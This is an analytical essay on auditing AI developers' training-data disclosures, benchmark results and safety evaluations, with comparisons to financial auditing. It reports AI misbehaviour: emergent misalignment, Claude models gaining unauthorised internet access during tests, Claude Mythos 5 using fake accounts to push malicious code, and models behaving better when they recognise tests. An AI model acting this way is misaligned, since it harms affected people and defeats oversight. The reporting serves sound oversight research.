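Compliance with the EU law started slowly. In *Quality Assessment of Public Summary of Training Content for GPAI models*, Blankvoort, Pandit and Gahntz (2026) report that an exhaustive search found only five summaries by 12 January 2026. Tech Policy Press reported in *How Big AI Developers are Skirting a Mandate for Training Data Transparency* that leading developers such as OpenAI, Google and xAI still had not published any in March.

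Enforcement seems to have helped. The researchers' online tracker, AI Accountability Lab's *GPAI Training Transparency*, listed 80 summaries by early December. It also listed 46 models that seemed to need a summary but had none that the researchers could find. The count of 46 is preliminary, because a model built on another may need only a summary of its additional data, or none if the content is identical.

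The tracker grades summaries on transparency and usefulness. The small French developer Pleias received A+ for both on one summary. OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra received C+ and D+, Google's Gemini 3 Pro C+ and C, and DeepSeek-V4 D+ for both. Blankvoort and colleagues built the grades from 242 detailed criteria, most of which concern whether information is present, clear and easy to use. Correctness is one of their six dimensions, but researchers working from public documents cannot check a summary against the training data. A high grade therefore means that a summary is informative, whereas an auditor's opinion would address whether it is true.

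Public summaries of training data often omit the details an auditor would check first. AI Accountability Lab's *Enforcement day is here! 39 public summaries assessed, 20 still missing* (2026) reports that most providers say they used Common Crawl but not which version. The versions cover different periods, so a publisher cannot check whether its pages were included. No provider named the specific websites it crawled, although the form asks for them, and some did not name their crawlers. Others used wording such as "may use", which leaves unclear whether they took the step described.

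Shen and colleagues report that OpenAI and Google posted short, general statements under the Californian law. Google posted a single statement for all its generative AI services, in which it says that the datasets may include copyrighted material. Anthropic's statement was the most detailed of the three, but Shen and colleagues consider none of them specific enough to protect copyright or personal data. xAI sued to block the law in 2025, arguing that it forces companies to reveal trade secrets and violates their freedom of speech.

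Food labels have inspired many proposals for AI disclosure, but they have not been reliably accurate. Shen and colleagues cite random samples from 1994 in which the US food regulator found that 48 percent of products misstated their vitamin A and C content. The regulators later stopped random sampling. Training data disclosures would be harder to check, because an inspector can measure the vitamins in a food, while someone who has only a finished model has no equally direct way to measure what data it was trained on.

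### The list of books in Bartz v. Anthropic

A court can obtain much more detail than either disclosure law requires. In August 2024, three authors sued Anthropic for copying their books. About seven months later, Anthropic revealed that it had also downloaded books from two pirate libraries, Library Genesis (LibGen) and Pirate Library Mirror (PiLiMi), according to the plaintiffs' lawyers at Susman Godfrey and Lieff Cabraser in their *Notice of Motion and Motion for Final Approval of Settlement* (2026). By the time the case settled, Anthropic had handed over more than 2 million pages of documents, and the plaintiffs' lawyers had taken 20 depositions.

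Some of the records in the case resemble a stock count. According to the US District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order on Class Certification*, Anthropic already had 5 million copies from LibGen when its engineers compared them with the 7 million in PiLiMi. They downloaded only the 2 million that were missing from LibGen. This comparison was a kind of reconciliation, though the engineers did it to collect books.

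When the judge let the authors sue on behalf of others, he ordered Anthropic to provide the titles, authors, publishers and ISBNs (standard book numbers) of the pirated books. The plaintiffs then had to file a complete list (Publishers Weekly, *Judge Rules Class Action Suit Against Anthropic Can Proceed*, 2025). The Romance Studio's *Anthropic Settlement Portal Goes Live* reports the approximate numbers from the settlement's explanation.

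| Step | Number |
|---|---|
| Files downloaded | 7 million |
| Duplicates | −3 million |
| Works in other languages | −2.5 million |
| English-language works | 1.5 million |
| Works that did not meet the legal criteria | About −1 million |
| Works on the final list | 482,460 |

A book qualified for the list only if it had an ISBN or Amazon's equivalent number and its owner had registered the copyright in time. The list is therefore much shorter than a full list of what Anthropic copied. It covers the books whose owners could legally claim money, and a privacy regulator or safety researcher would have needed a different list from the same files.

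The lawyers say they and their experts spent thousands of hours matching data from several sources. According to the Anthropic Copyright Settlement's *Search Tips*, the book numbers generally came from the text of the downloaded files, the pirate libraries' catalogues or the official copyright registrations. The registrations are the most independent source, because a government office kept them for reasons unrelated to the case. They can confirm that a book exists and who registered it, but not that Anthropic downloaded it.

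The catalogues contained errors. Anthropic's expert said that a public list of mistakes in LibGen had grown by about one entry for every 400 books. At that rate, about 17,500 of 7 million books would be wrongly identified, according to Authors Alliance's *Bartz v. Anthropic* (2025). The true number could be higher, since the list contains only mistakes that somebody noticed.

The court papers also mention a test of 82 popular titles, of which 65, 70 and 78 appeared in the three pirate collections at issue. An auditor could not project these results onto the millions of other files in the collections, because popular books are more likely than obscure ones to be in a pirate library.

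The third collection, Books3, shows how poor records can protect a developer. The judge left it out of the class action because its titles and authors were too hard to identify, according to the law firm Benesch. Its rightsholders could still sue separately, but few authors can afford to. If the law penalises only developers whose records are good enough to produce a list, developers have a reason to keep worse records.

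Dates also caused confusion. Many authors had found their books in a LibGen search tool published by *The Atlantic* and wondered why they were missing from the settlement list. The Authors Guild's *Anthropic Settlement FAQ* explains that the magazine's data dated from March 2025, whereas Anthropic had finished downloading by August 2022. Auditors face a similar cut-off problem at the end of every financial year. Some downloads had also failed, according to the *Frequently Asked Questions about the Anthropic/AI Settlement* published by SFWA, an association of science fiction and fantasy writers.

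The terms of the settlement provide some evidence that the list is complete. Anthropic agreed to pay $1.5 billion for up to 500,000 works and $3,000 for each work beyond that. It could have added about 17,500 works to the draft list at no extra cost, and each addition would have protected it from another claim. The plaintiffs' lawyers argue that Anthropic would have added any qualifying works it knew of. Given these incentives, this seems a good argument, but it is weaker for books that Anthropic could not identify.

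The settlement covers only listed works, so the judge did not have to decide whether the list was complete. Some objectors complained that their books were missing, but the owners of unlisted works keep their right to sue. This is a sensible way to end a lawsuit, but an auditor could not define completeness by the list itself, because any list would then count as complete.

Owners had claimed 440,490 of the listed works, or 91.3 percent, by April 2026, according to the US District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order Granting Final Approval of Class Action Settlement* (2026). The claims provide outside confirmation that most entries correspond to real books with real owners, but little evidence about which works the list omits.

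The list, though detailed, covers only what Anthropic downloaded, which is part of the first line of the stock table and not the last. Anthropic stated in the settlement that no part of the two libraries was in the training data of any model it had released commercially. The court's order quotes this as Anthropic's statement. To test it, an auditor would have to compare the listed books with the data files used for each model.

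Under the settlement, Anthropic must eventually destroy the pirated files. An auditor who later wanted to compare them with the training data would need other copies of the books or hashes of the destroyed files. Hashes would help only if the files had gone into training unchanged, because extracting the text from an e-book produces a new file with a different hash.

### Tracing a sample back to its source

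An auditor can test a developer's description of its data without a complete list of works. It may be enough to draw passages at random from the training files and trace each one to its source. If the developer deposited a hash of its data list before training and a replay confirms that the model was trained on those files, the auditor also knows that the passages came from the data actually used.

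Suppose the developer has recorded half a million pirated books as web pages, and the books make up 50 billion of the 15 trillion tokens. A sample of about 900 randomly chosen tokens, each with the passage around it, has a 95 percent chance of including at least one from the books. At 15 minutes per passage, tracing the sample to its sources would take about 225 hours and cost much less than the litigation.

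The auditor has to sample tokens rather than documents. If the average document has 1,000 tokens, the books are only one in 30,000 documents, and an auditor sampling documents would need about 90,000 draws for the same chance. Similarly, financial auditors sample dollars instead of invoices so that large invoices are more likely to be selected.

Text found in training data can be hard to interpret. A page from a novel could come from a pirate library, a licensed copy, or a website that posted the novel without permission. The text is the same in each case, so the auditor may need the original file, its download date and the program that processed it. A dataset's licence can also mislead. The Commission warns that a dataset may be free to download but contain content that is still subject to restrictions, including a ban on training.

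An auditor can check licensed material more like an ordinary purchase, by tracing it to a contract and a payment and asking the supplier to confirm what it delivered. But the payment does not show how many tokens the developer used, or whether it kept using the data after the licence expired. The auditor can check both by sampling files only if each file carries a reference to its licence.

### Looking for data in a finished model

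Outsiders rarely have access to the training files, so researchers have tried to infer their contents from the model. Training improves a model's predictions of the text it trained on. A membership inference test therefore compares how well the model predicts a given passage with how well it predicts similar text that was not in the training data. If the model predicts the passage much better, the passage may have been in the training data.

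Shen and colleagues call it "extremely challenging" to verify a description of training data from the model alone. The same texts appear in many sources, so a model might predict a famous speech well because its training data included the speech in a newspaper rather than in the book in question. A model can also retain a text without repeating it, so failure to extract the text proves little. Successful extraction can also mislead. In one experiment they cite, models wrote out passages that were not in their training data, apparently by joining shorter fragments.

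Training data is hard to verify partly because it is unclear what counts as being "in" the data. An inspector who searches the training files for an exact sentence will miss a paraphrase or a translation, so a developer could hide its use of a book by having a model rewrite the book before training on it. *Open Problems in Technical AI Governance* (Reuel, Bucknall et al., 2024) lists the verification of training data as an unsolved problem.

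False alarms would be a serious problem even for a fairly good test. Suppose a test flags 80 percent of the books a model trained on and 5 percent of those it did not. If a publisher tests 100,000 books, of which the developer used 1,000, it will get 800 correct flags and 4,950 false ones, so only about one flag in seven will be correct. The publisher would do better to test whether the developer used the collection as a whole, because a small advantage across thousands of passages is harder to dismiss as chance.

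Shen and colleagues distinguish between checking that the disclosed data were used and checking that the disclosure includes everything. These correspond to existence and completeness. Tests on the model can give some evidence of existence, because the verifier knows which text to try. To test completeness, the verifier would have to guess what the developer left out.

A rightsholder such as a publisher can make future use of its text easier to detect by hiding a unique invented sentence, called a canary, in its web pages and later testing whether a model recognises it. Since the sentence appears nowhere else, recognition is strong evidence that the developer used those pages or a copy of them. The publisher's own record of where and when it planted the sentence is close to the independent second record that web text normally lacks. However, a developer might filter out the canaries, or the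 model might not learn them well enough for the test to work. Publishers also cannot add canaries to text that developers have already copied.

### Harmful data in an accurate record

If all these checks worked perfectly, an auditor could confirm what the training data were and where they came from, but not how they affected the model. Researchers found that training GPT-4o on code with security flaws led it to give malicious answers to questions unrelated to code. *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment* (Wang, Dupre la Tour and colleagues, 2026) reports the same effect, known as emergent misalignment, under a range of other conditions. A list that described the flawed code as "computer code" would be accurate, but few readers would guess its effect on the model.

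*Automated Subtle Emergent Misalignment Research* (Balcells Obeso et al., October 2026) showed that data can pass safety screening and still make a model misaligned, meaning that the model behaves in ways its developers did not intend. An auditor could therefore confirm that a developer had listed every source correctly and screened every file without establishing that the data were harmless.

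## Evaluation records

A developer has to test a finished model to find out how the training data affected it. Most tests take little compute compared with training, so an auditor can repeat them, but a developer can also run the same test many times and publish only the best result.

### What a score depends on

A model can have more than one score on the same benchmark, though people often treat the score as a property of the model, like its number of parameters. *Attestable Audits* (Schnabl, Hugenroth and colleagues, 2025) gives four scores for Meta's small model Llama-3.1-8B on MMLU, a multiple-choice exam in dozens of academic subjects.

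| Conditions | Score |
|---|---|
| Parameters rounded to 4 bits, no worked examples in the prompt, unreadable answers count as wrong | 51.4% |
| The same, but leaving out unreadable answers | 57.4% |
| Parameters at 16 bits, no worked examples | 58.9% |
| Published result, with five worked examples in the prompt | 66.7% |

The scores differ by up to 15 points, though none is false. The rule for unreadable answers accounts for 6 points, because the grading software could not interpret about one answer in ten. The 4-bit model's score also varied from 48.6 to 52.6 percent across three computer set-ups, mainly because a model's output is partly random.

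The number of attempts can matter even more. A model that solves a task 30 percent of the time will solve it at least once in ten independent attempts 97 percent of the time. Tools such as web search also raise scores. When another AI model grades the answers, updating the grader can change the scores even if the tested model stays the same.

To repeat a test, an outsider needs a record of all these choices.

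| Part of the record | What it should contain |
|---|---|
| Model | Hash of the parameters, standing instructions, active safeguards |
| Questions | Exact version of the test, and any questions the developer left out |
| Prompts | Full text the model received, including worked examples |
| Tools | Software, internet access, limits on time and tokens |
| Attempts | Number per question, and the rule for choosing among them |
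| Grader | Code or model version, instructions, treatment of unreadable answers |
| Output | Every answer, with its date |

An auditor who has the full output can grade the answers again without running the model, even if the developer has since retired it. Rerunning the test gives stronger evidence, because someone could have edited the stored answers, but the auditor needs access to the model and has to accept small differences between runs.

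A detailed record can still be wrong about what happened. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) describes four incidents in which its Claude models gained unauthorised access to other organisations' systems during tests. An outside partner had built the tests, and the instructions told Claude that it was in a simulation without internet access, but a configuration error meant that it did have access. An auditor who read only the instructions would have recorded the tests as offline, but a separate log of network traffic would have shown the connection.

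### Three claims behind one score

A developer that publishes a score implicitly makes three claims:

1. It ran the test as described.
2. It reported every relevant run.
3. The score measures what the developer says it measures.

An audit trail can support the claim that the test ran as described, because software can log almost everything in the table above. To show that no run is missing, a developer also needs to register each run before it knows the result. Leading medical journals have required this of clinical trials since 2005, because researchers tended to publish the trials that worked. An audit trail cannot show whether a test measures, for example, honesty or only the ability to sound honest, because that depends on the test's design.

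Anthropic's search for its own incidents shows that a complete list is hard to compile afterwards. The company first scanned about 141,000 transcripts of tests in which it believed Claude could have had internet access, and found three incidents. In August 2026, while collecting transcripts to share with the evaluation group METR, it noticed a set that the scan had missed, which contained a fourth incident. It then searched about 481 million transcripts. Software flagged 9.2 million of them for signs of internet access, and Claude reviewed those. Anthropic reports no further cases of similar severity.

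The first search failed because it started from a list of tests Anthropic believed were affected. The larger search is much better evidence, although it depends on the software's flags and on one Claude model judging others. A random sample of the unflagged transcripts would add little. If an auditor read 3,000 of them and found no incidents, this would show with 95 percent confidence only that fewer than one in 1,000 contained an incident. Among some 472 million transcripts, there could still be hundreds of thousands with incidents.

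### Twenty-seven variants of Llama 4

Visitors to Chatbot Arena, a website run by LMArena, type in a prompt, read answers from two anonymous models and vote for the better one. LMArena calculates each model's score from its wins and losses and the strength of its opponents. A model that leads another by 100 points should win about 64 percent of the votes between them, not counting ties.

*The Leaderboard Illusion* (Singh, Nan and colleagues, 2025) analysed 2 million of these contests and found that some developers had tested several private variants of a model and published the score of only one. Meta had 27 private variants on the main leaderboard between January and March 2025, shortly before it released its Llama 4 models. Google had 10 and Amazon had 7, according to The Decoder. Meta also had 16 on a separate leaderboard for models that handle images, for a total of 43. The researchers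 identified the anonymous models partly from the models' own answers about their identity, which can be wrong. But LMArena, which disputed several of the paper's other figures, did not dispute the count of 27.

Testing many variants raises the published score even if all of them are equally good. Each measured score is then the true level plus a random error, and the developer publishes the highest. On average, the highest of n scores exceeds the true level by

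excess = s × n ∫ x φ(x) Φ(x)ⁿ⁻¹ dx,

where s is the standard error of one score, φ(x) is the density of the standard normal distribution at x, and Φ(x) is the probability of a value below x. The formula takes the average of the largest error, using the chance that one variant has an error of x standard errors and all the others have smaller ones. For 27 variants, the excess is 2.0 standard errors.

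The standard error depends on the number of votes. Singh and colleagues submitted two identical copies of Aya-Vision-8B, which scored 1,052 and 1,069. Their margins of error were about 21 points, which implies a standard error of about 11. LMArena's *Our Response to 'The Leaderboard Illusion' Writeup* estimates that the best of 50 variants, with 3,000 votes, gains about 11 points, which implies a standard error of about 5.

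| Variants tested | Excess in standard errors | Points, if the standard error is 11 | Points, if it is 5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.56 | 6 | 3 |
| 10 | 1.54 | 17 | 8 |
| 27 | 2.00 | 22 | 10 |
| 50 | 2.25 | 25 | 11 |

These gains are small, but neighboring models on the leaderboard are often only a few points apart. Four other models ranked between the two identical copies. LMArena objects that the copies' margins of error overlap, so the difference is ordinary noise. This is true, but a developer that publishes the better of two scores benefits from that noise.

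The paper's larger claims are less convincing. From simulations, it reports a gain of about 100 points from 10 variants in one passage and about 50 points from 20 variants in another. With standard errors like those in the table, gains of this size would require the variants to differ in quality, and LMArena complains that the researchers chose the spread in quality arbitrarily.

If the variants do differ, part of the gain is real, because the developer has found a better model. Suppose the variants' true scores have a standard deviation of 10 points and the standard error of each measured score is also 10. The highest-scoring of 27 variants will then score about 28 points above the average variant, and about half of that will be luck. LMArena says it is good to help developers find their best model. That is a fair defence of private testing, but it doesn't justify publishing the winning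 score without saying how many variants were tested.

LMArena also argues that new votes soon dilute the bias. If the votes from private testing remain in the score, an equal number of new votes halves the bias, but reducing it to a tenth takes nine times as many new votes as private ones. By then, the developer may have announced its ranking. In response to the paper, LMArena planned to mark a score as provisional until 2,000 new votes arrived if the developer had tested more than 10 variants at once. Singh and colleagues wanted it to publish every score permanently and to limit developers to perhaps three variants at a time. Both sides have an interest in the outcome, since several of the researchers work for Cohere, whose models compete on the leaderboard, and LMArena needs developers to supply the models it ranks.

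The two sides also count Cohere's own private variants differently, with the researchers reporting four and LMArena nine. LMArena's count includes models that handle images and covers a longer period, which may explain the difference. Any register of tests would need a rule for which types of model and what period to count.

LMArena keeps its own log of every variant, which an auditor could compare with the developer's. Benchmarks that developers run on their own machines usually have no second log, and compute records would not reveal extra attempts because each one uses so little compute. The 200-billion-parameter model from the earlier example needs about 2 × 10¹⁷ FLOP to answer 500 questions at 1,000 tokens each, which takes a single chip about eight minutes at 40 percent utilisation. A better solution is for the benchmark's owner to keep the questions on its own server and log each attempt.

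Developers can also choose which benchmark results to report. When METR (2026) assessed Claude Mythos 5.1 before its release, Anthropic supplied scores on 212 benchmarks. METR ran only a few tests of its own, over ten business days. If a new model were exactly as good as its predecessor, about five of 212 benchmarks would show an improvement of more than two standard errors by chance. A developer could report only those five without misstating any score.

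In the Llama 4 case, the description of the tested model was also misleading. Llama 4 Maverick rose to second place on the leaderboard in April 2025, but users who tried it were unimpressed, according to the news article *Researchers Say the Most Popular Tool for Grading AIs Unfairly Favors Meta*. Meta had entered a different version from the one it released. In a statement quoted in Birchtree's *meta got tricky with llm benchmarks*, LMArena said Meta should have made it clearer that the version it entered was "a customized model to optimize for human preference". The released version scored significantly lower, The Decoder reports.

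### Proving which model took the test

Cryptography can expose a substitution like Meta's without making the developer reveal its model. One approach relies on secure hardware and another on mathematical proof.

Schnabl and colleagues use an enclave, a sealed part of a computer whose contents even the machine's operator cannot read or change. The test takes four steps:

1. The developer loads its encrypted model into the enclave, and the auditor loads the encrypted questions and grading code.
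2. The enclave runs the test.
3. The chip signs a statement that links the hashes of the model, questions and code to the score.
4. The enclave publishes the statement in a public log.

Neither side sees the other's material. If the developer later also serves customers from an enclave, the chip can sign a similar statement for each answer, showing that the tested model produced it.

The prototype ran the 4-bit version of Llama-3.1-8B on CPUs because its enclaves could not use GPUs. Using CPUs raised the cost by a factor of about 22, and the enclave raised it by a further factor of 2.2, so the test cost about 48 times as much as on a GPU ($5.80 instead of $0.12 per 100,000 tokens). It was also about 110 times slower, so a test that generates a million tokens would take more than six days instead of about 80 minutes. The researchers expect secure GPUs to reduce the cost overhead to perhaps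 a factor of five, but the secure GPUs available to them could not combine several chips to run a larger model. Users also have to trust the hardware maker.

Anthropic's *Progress on provable inference for large language models* (2026) presents FlashProve, which replaces that trust with a zero-knowledge proof that a particular model produced a particular reply. The proof convinces a checker of this without revealing the model's parameters. The developer first publishes a cryptographic commitment to the parameters, then attaches a proof to each reply.

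Pogorelec (2026), in *Anthropic open-sources FlashProve, its provable inference prototype for MoE models*, reports that the team tested FlashProve on Llama 4 Maverick, the model Meta had switched. Maverick is far larger than the model in the enclave, with 400 billion parameters, about 17 billion of them active for each token. A proof for a 1,024-token request takes up about 19 megabytes and takes about 17 seconds to verify. Generating replies with proofs took about 72 times as much GPU time as ordinary use, and about 94 times as much under the heaviest load.

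A 72-fold overhead would be too expensive for a company that serves millions of customers, but it is affordable for many tests. At the reported speed of 110 tokens per second on one H100 chip, 500 requests of 1,024 tokens would take about 80 minutes and cost less than $3 at $2 an hour. Long tests of AI agents would be harder, because a single task that used 10 million tokens would take more than a day at the same speed.

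The proof is also only as reliable as the software that checks it. The team used the proof assistant Lean to show that one version of the checker accepts only valid proofs. However, Pogorelec notes that the team does not guarantee that its paper, its Lean proofs and the code people run all describe the same system.

If Meta had committed to the released version of Maverick, it could not have produced valid proofs for the leaderboard version's replies. But neither technique would have exposed the other private variants, because a developer can test 27 variants in private and then run an attested test on the best one. FlashProve also covers only the model's replies, so an auditor would still have to grade them and check any tools the model used.

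### Questions the model has already seen

A score can also mislead when every part of the record is accurate. Developers usually present a benchmark as a test of whether a model can solve new problems. If the questions were in the training data, the model may remember the answers, which researchers call contamination. Suppose a model can solve 60 percent of new questions and has memorised the answers to 20 percent of the test. It will score

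20% + 80% × 60% = 68%.

An auditor who repeats the test will get about 68 percent too.

Training on questions similar to those in a test can have a comparable effect, even if the training data contains no exact copies. Singh and colleagues trained models on different mixtures of data and tested them on ArenaHard, a fixed set of 500 questions like those on Chatbot Arena. As the share of Arena data rose from zero to 70 percent, the model's win rate rose from 23.5 to 49.9 percent. The Arena data helped little on other tasks. LMArena points out that an AI model judges ArenaHard, so the result does not apply directly to a leaderboard based on human votes. The experiment still shows that a developer can double a result on one benchmark without making the model much better in general.

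Chatbot Arena also gives developers material for this kind of training, because a developer that hosts its own model receives every prompt that visitors send to that model. Singh and colleagues collected 5.9 percent of the prompts with one variant on the site and 19.4 percent with three. They estimate that Google and OpenAI each received about a fifth of all the data. Private variants therefore give a developer more prompts to train on as well as more scores to choose from.

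An auditor who has the training files can use software to search them for test questions, but the software will reliably find only close copies. The order of events is better evidence, because if a developer deposits a hash of its complete data list in March and someone else writes the questions in April, the questions cannot be in that data. Each set of questions can be used this way only once, since the developer may keep the questions it receives during the test and train its next model on them.

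### Models that recognise tests

A model may also behave differently because it recognises that it is being tested. Suppose it misbehaves in 20 percent of real cases of some kind, but recognises 90 percent of the tests and always behaves well in those. The measured rate will be 2 percent. Further runs will narrow the margin of error around 2 percent but won't bring the estimate closer to 20 percent.

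A dispute about Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 suggests this is a practical problem. The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) gave the model a hacking exercise with internet access and without the safeguards on customers' models. In nine of 43 runs, it took actions outside the exercise that affected real people and organisations, according to Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026). In one case, it used fake accounts to press a real developer to approve malicious code. Nine of 43 is 21 percent, but with so few runs the true rate under those conditions could plausibly be anywhere from 11 to 35 percent.

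Anthropic and AISI agree that Mythos 5 was the most aggressive model they tested and that newer models behaved better, but they disagree about why. XenoSpectrum's *Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 Used Fake Accounts to Push Malicious Code* (2026) reports that the newer models may have been trained better or may have noticed that they were being tested. More runs of the same test would not settle this, because the newer models would behave well in it under either explanation.

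Recognizing a test might also make a model look worse than it is. In the four earlier incidents, Claude had been told that the targets were simulated, and a model that believes this may attack more freely than it otherwise would.

Records can provide some clues about whether a model behaves differently when tested. If a developer saves the model's written reasoning, an auditor can count how often it mentions being tested. That count is probably too low, since a model can recognise a test without writing it down. An auditor could also compare test results with logs of ordinary use. If a model misbehaved much more often in real work than in tests of similar tasks, the tests would be a poor guide. But this comparison could miss rare, serious misbehaviour that has not yet occurred in ordinary use.

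### METR's review of Anthropic's risk report

In October 2026, METR published a review of an argument that depends heavily on such tests. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026), dated August, concluded that the risk of catastrophic harm from misalignment in the company's models was low as of July. It supported this conclusion with eight claims, including that the models are unlikely to have strong abilities that they hide, and that unnoticed severe and pervasive misalignment is very unlikely.

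Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) based *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* only on Anthropic's internal version of the report, and describe their review as relatively lightweight. Anthropic could have vetoed or redacted the review but did neither. METR made minor changes after Anthropic commented but kept its conclusions.

METR's best guess was that the risk was indeed low, mainly because the models' capabilities were limited, not because of Anthropic's safeguards or alignment training. This reason will become weaker as models improve. METR called the report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment" and was not confident that the methods would detect a higher risk.

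More complete public records would have helped readers with part of this. Examples that Anthropic left out of the public version led Jurkovic and colleagues to think that its monitoring was weaker than the public evidence suggested. But the central claim concerns misalignment that nobody has noticed. A complete register would list every test that found no such misalignment, without showing whether those tests could have detected it. One limitation Anthropic lists is that its models may recognise tests more often than it believes.

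Financial auditors can judge an estimate against accepted methods. Cotra (2026) argues in *Evidence about risk should be transparent* that no such methods exist for measuring whether an AI system might try to escape human control. Developers report scores on alignment benchmarks, but it is hard to tell whether training merely taught the models to do well on the tests. Cotra therefore worries that talk of "auditing" is premature.

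An earlier METR review, from May 2026, shows the difference between checking a record and judging what it means. METR (2026) examined another part of Anthropic's risk reporting, which relied on a survey about how people inside the company used its model. METR found that Anthropic had counted a missing answer as a negative one, an error that any auditor with the original responses could find. Its more serious objections, which correcting the count would not have resolved, were that the sample was too small, the answer options too coarse and the framing poor. METR agreed that the risk was very low, but partly because of evidence that appeared later, including its own tests.

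METR had access to extensive non-public data for a separate assessment of how much AI was speeding up Anthropic's research. Much of the confidential evidence still had several plausible interpretations, and researchers at both organisations remained uncertain, according to METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR had found most informative, so outsiders cannot judge it for themselves. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), based on the same access, METR agreed that catastrophic risk from the July models was low, but thought the models might already have crossed Anthropic's early warning threshold.

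## Outside auditors, standards and liability

Anthropic could have vetoed METR's review of its risk report, and no professional standard specified what evidence METR should request. The review was still critical and useful, but readers had to judge METR's care and independence for themselves. Readers of a financial audit opinion have a firmer basis for that judgment, because the audit must meet five requirements that reviews of AI developers mostly do not meet.

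| Requirement | Financial audit | Review of an AI developer |
|---|---|---|
| Criteria | Accounting standards written by an outside board | Mostly the developer's own safety policies |
| Access | The auditor must qualify or withhold the opinion if evidence is missing | Each reviewer negotiates a contract, usually confidential |
| Competence | Licensed accountants | A small number of specialists, with no licence |
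| Independence | Rules on shareholdings, consulting work and job changes | Voluntary standards |
| Consequences | Fines, lawsuits and loss of registration | Some penalties for developers that make false statements, few for careless reviewers |

### Access and the four assurance levels

Brundage and colleagues propose four AI Assurance Levels (AALs), which tie the strength of an auditor's conclusion to what the auditor could see. Several of them work for organisations that carry out such assessments and would gain from more demand for them. The paper's cost figures are loose estimates.

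| Level | Time and cost | Access | Example of a conclusion | What the auditor could miss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AAL-1, limited | Weeks to a few months, $300,000–600,000 | Queries to several versions of the model, with safeguards on and off, and a few internal documents | Three weeks of tests found no sign that the model can reliably help with new kinds of cyberattack | Undisclosed systems and any deliberate concealment |
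| AAL-2, moderate | Months, $1 million or more | Some access to the model's internals, samples of logs and training data, compute records, staff interviews | The developer's test results hold up when repeated, and it followed its release procedure | Problems outside the samples, undisclosed training runs, sophisticated fraud |
| AAL-3, high | Several years, several million dollars a year | All models, training data and detailed logs, and internal messages about safety | The developer made no undisclosed training run above an agreed size | Tampered monitoring equipment, collusion between several parties |
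| AAL-4, very high | Continuous, several million dollars a year | The same, plus tamper-evident logs on all equipment and unannounced inspections | The developer kept to agreed restrictions, even allowing for attempts to cheat | Methods of evasion that nobody has thought of |

At AAL-1, the auditor tests the model but accepts most of what the developer says about itself. Under some standards in other fields, this would not count as an audit. At AAL-2, the auditor relies mainly on evidence it gathers directly. For example, it repeats a sample of the developer's evaluations and reads samples of the test logs, which could reveal that the developer published only its best results. AAL-2 is the lowest level at which an audit trail would make much difference.

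An AAL-2 auditor still assumes that the company is not actively deceiving anyone. Financial auditors are not allowed to assume this, because their standards require them to look for material errors caused by fraud as well as by mistakes. They still miss many frauds. Reasonable assurance in the financial sense would therefore fall between AAL-2 and AAL-3.

An auditor would need AAL-3 or higher to conclude that a list of large training runs is complete. That conclusion depends on compute accounting, which cannot yet find a small hidden run on a busy cluster, so the agreed threshold for a large run would have to be high enough that available measurements can detect any run above it.

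In January 2026, Brundage and colleagues expected AAL-2 to become feasible by mid-2026. They thought AAL-3 might be possible in early 2027 and AAL-4 in late 2027 if significant investment began soon. They recommend AAL-1 for frontier developers generally and AAL-2 as a near-term goal for the most advanced. Cost is a poor reason for a large developer to refuse, since Anthropic, at its third-quarter rate, spends $1 million on compute and infrastructure about every 13 minutes.

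Secrecy is a better reason, but the paper suggests ways to protect it, such as having auditors work on the company's premises or on secured devices. Auditors also need an environment where the developer cannot watch the tests. Anthropic and the UK's AI Security Institute have tried evaluation software that hides each side's material from the other, but only on small systems not in commercial use.

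Brundage and colleagues want auditors to draw an adverse conclusion if a developer refuses access without a good reason, as financial auditors do when a client withholds evidence. Today's reviewers would find this hard because they depend on the developer's goodwill to see its next model. It would be easier if a law required the audit, because the developer could not end the relationship.

The paper also proposes certificates that name the model version and safeguards they cover and lapse automatically after a material change. This would require auditors to agree on how large a change in a model's abilities counts as material, which they have not yet done.

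### The White House accord

On 29 September 2026, President Trump and the leaders of six AI companies signed the two-page White House Accord on Super Intelligence, the administration's new term for AI. Trump called the accord "morally binding". Mascellino (2026) reports in *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* that it creates no new regulatory requirements, although the signatories allow that it may eventually make sense to turn the measures into law.

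The companies promised four layers of controls and audits, which Free Press Journal's *US President Donald Trump, Tech Giants Sign 'Morally Binding' Frontier AI Safety* quotes in detail. These layers resemble what Sarbanes-Oxley and stock exchange rules require of listed companies, but they lack important parts.

| Layer | Nearest equivalent in a listed company | What is missing |
|---|---|---|
| Internal controls that monitor models' capabilities and alignment during training and use | Internal control over financial reporting | A yearly public assessment, certified by executives who face penalties |
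| An internal team that checks the controls and makes sure problems are fixed | Internal audit | Professional standards for the team's work |
| An "independent external auditor or evaluator" that assesses whether the controls work | The auditor's attestation under section 404(b) | Common criteria, a public opinion, and a body that inspects the auditors |
| An independent board committee that oversees the work and receives reports | The audit committee | An explicit power to hire the auditor and set the fee |

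The leaders personally signed the accord, but it was a promise about future conduct. A CFO certifies that a particular report is accurate, and a prosecutor can test that statement against the records.

The accord initially had no deadlines, but the administration's AI task force agreed on some at a 3 December meeting with SpaceX, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and Anthropic. By 31 December 2026, each company is to form its internal team, hire an external auditor, and announce a roadmap for technical controls. By 31 January 2027, it is to have minimum internal standards for those controls, and it will "aim" to have the board committee meet to review compliance. Stan (2026) points out in *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’* that the pledges remain voluntary and that the auditors have no deadline for finishing their work.

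The auditors will therefore arrive a month before the standards they are supposed to apply. Accountants must normally confirm that suitable criteria exist before they accept this kind of work. Starting early could help if the auditors expose gaps in the drafts, but an auditor who helps write a company's standards will be less independent when judging them later.

The wording of the pledge has also changed. Under the accord, an outsider assesses whether the company's controls work, but in the White House statement quoted in The Jerusalem Post's *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor*, the companies agreed to hire an auditor "to monitor model safety". An auditor that does the monitoring becomes one of the controls, so someone else has to check whether it works.

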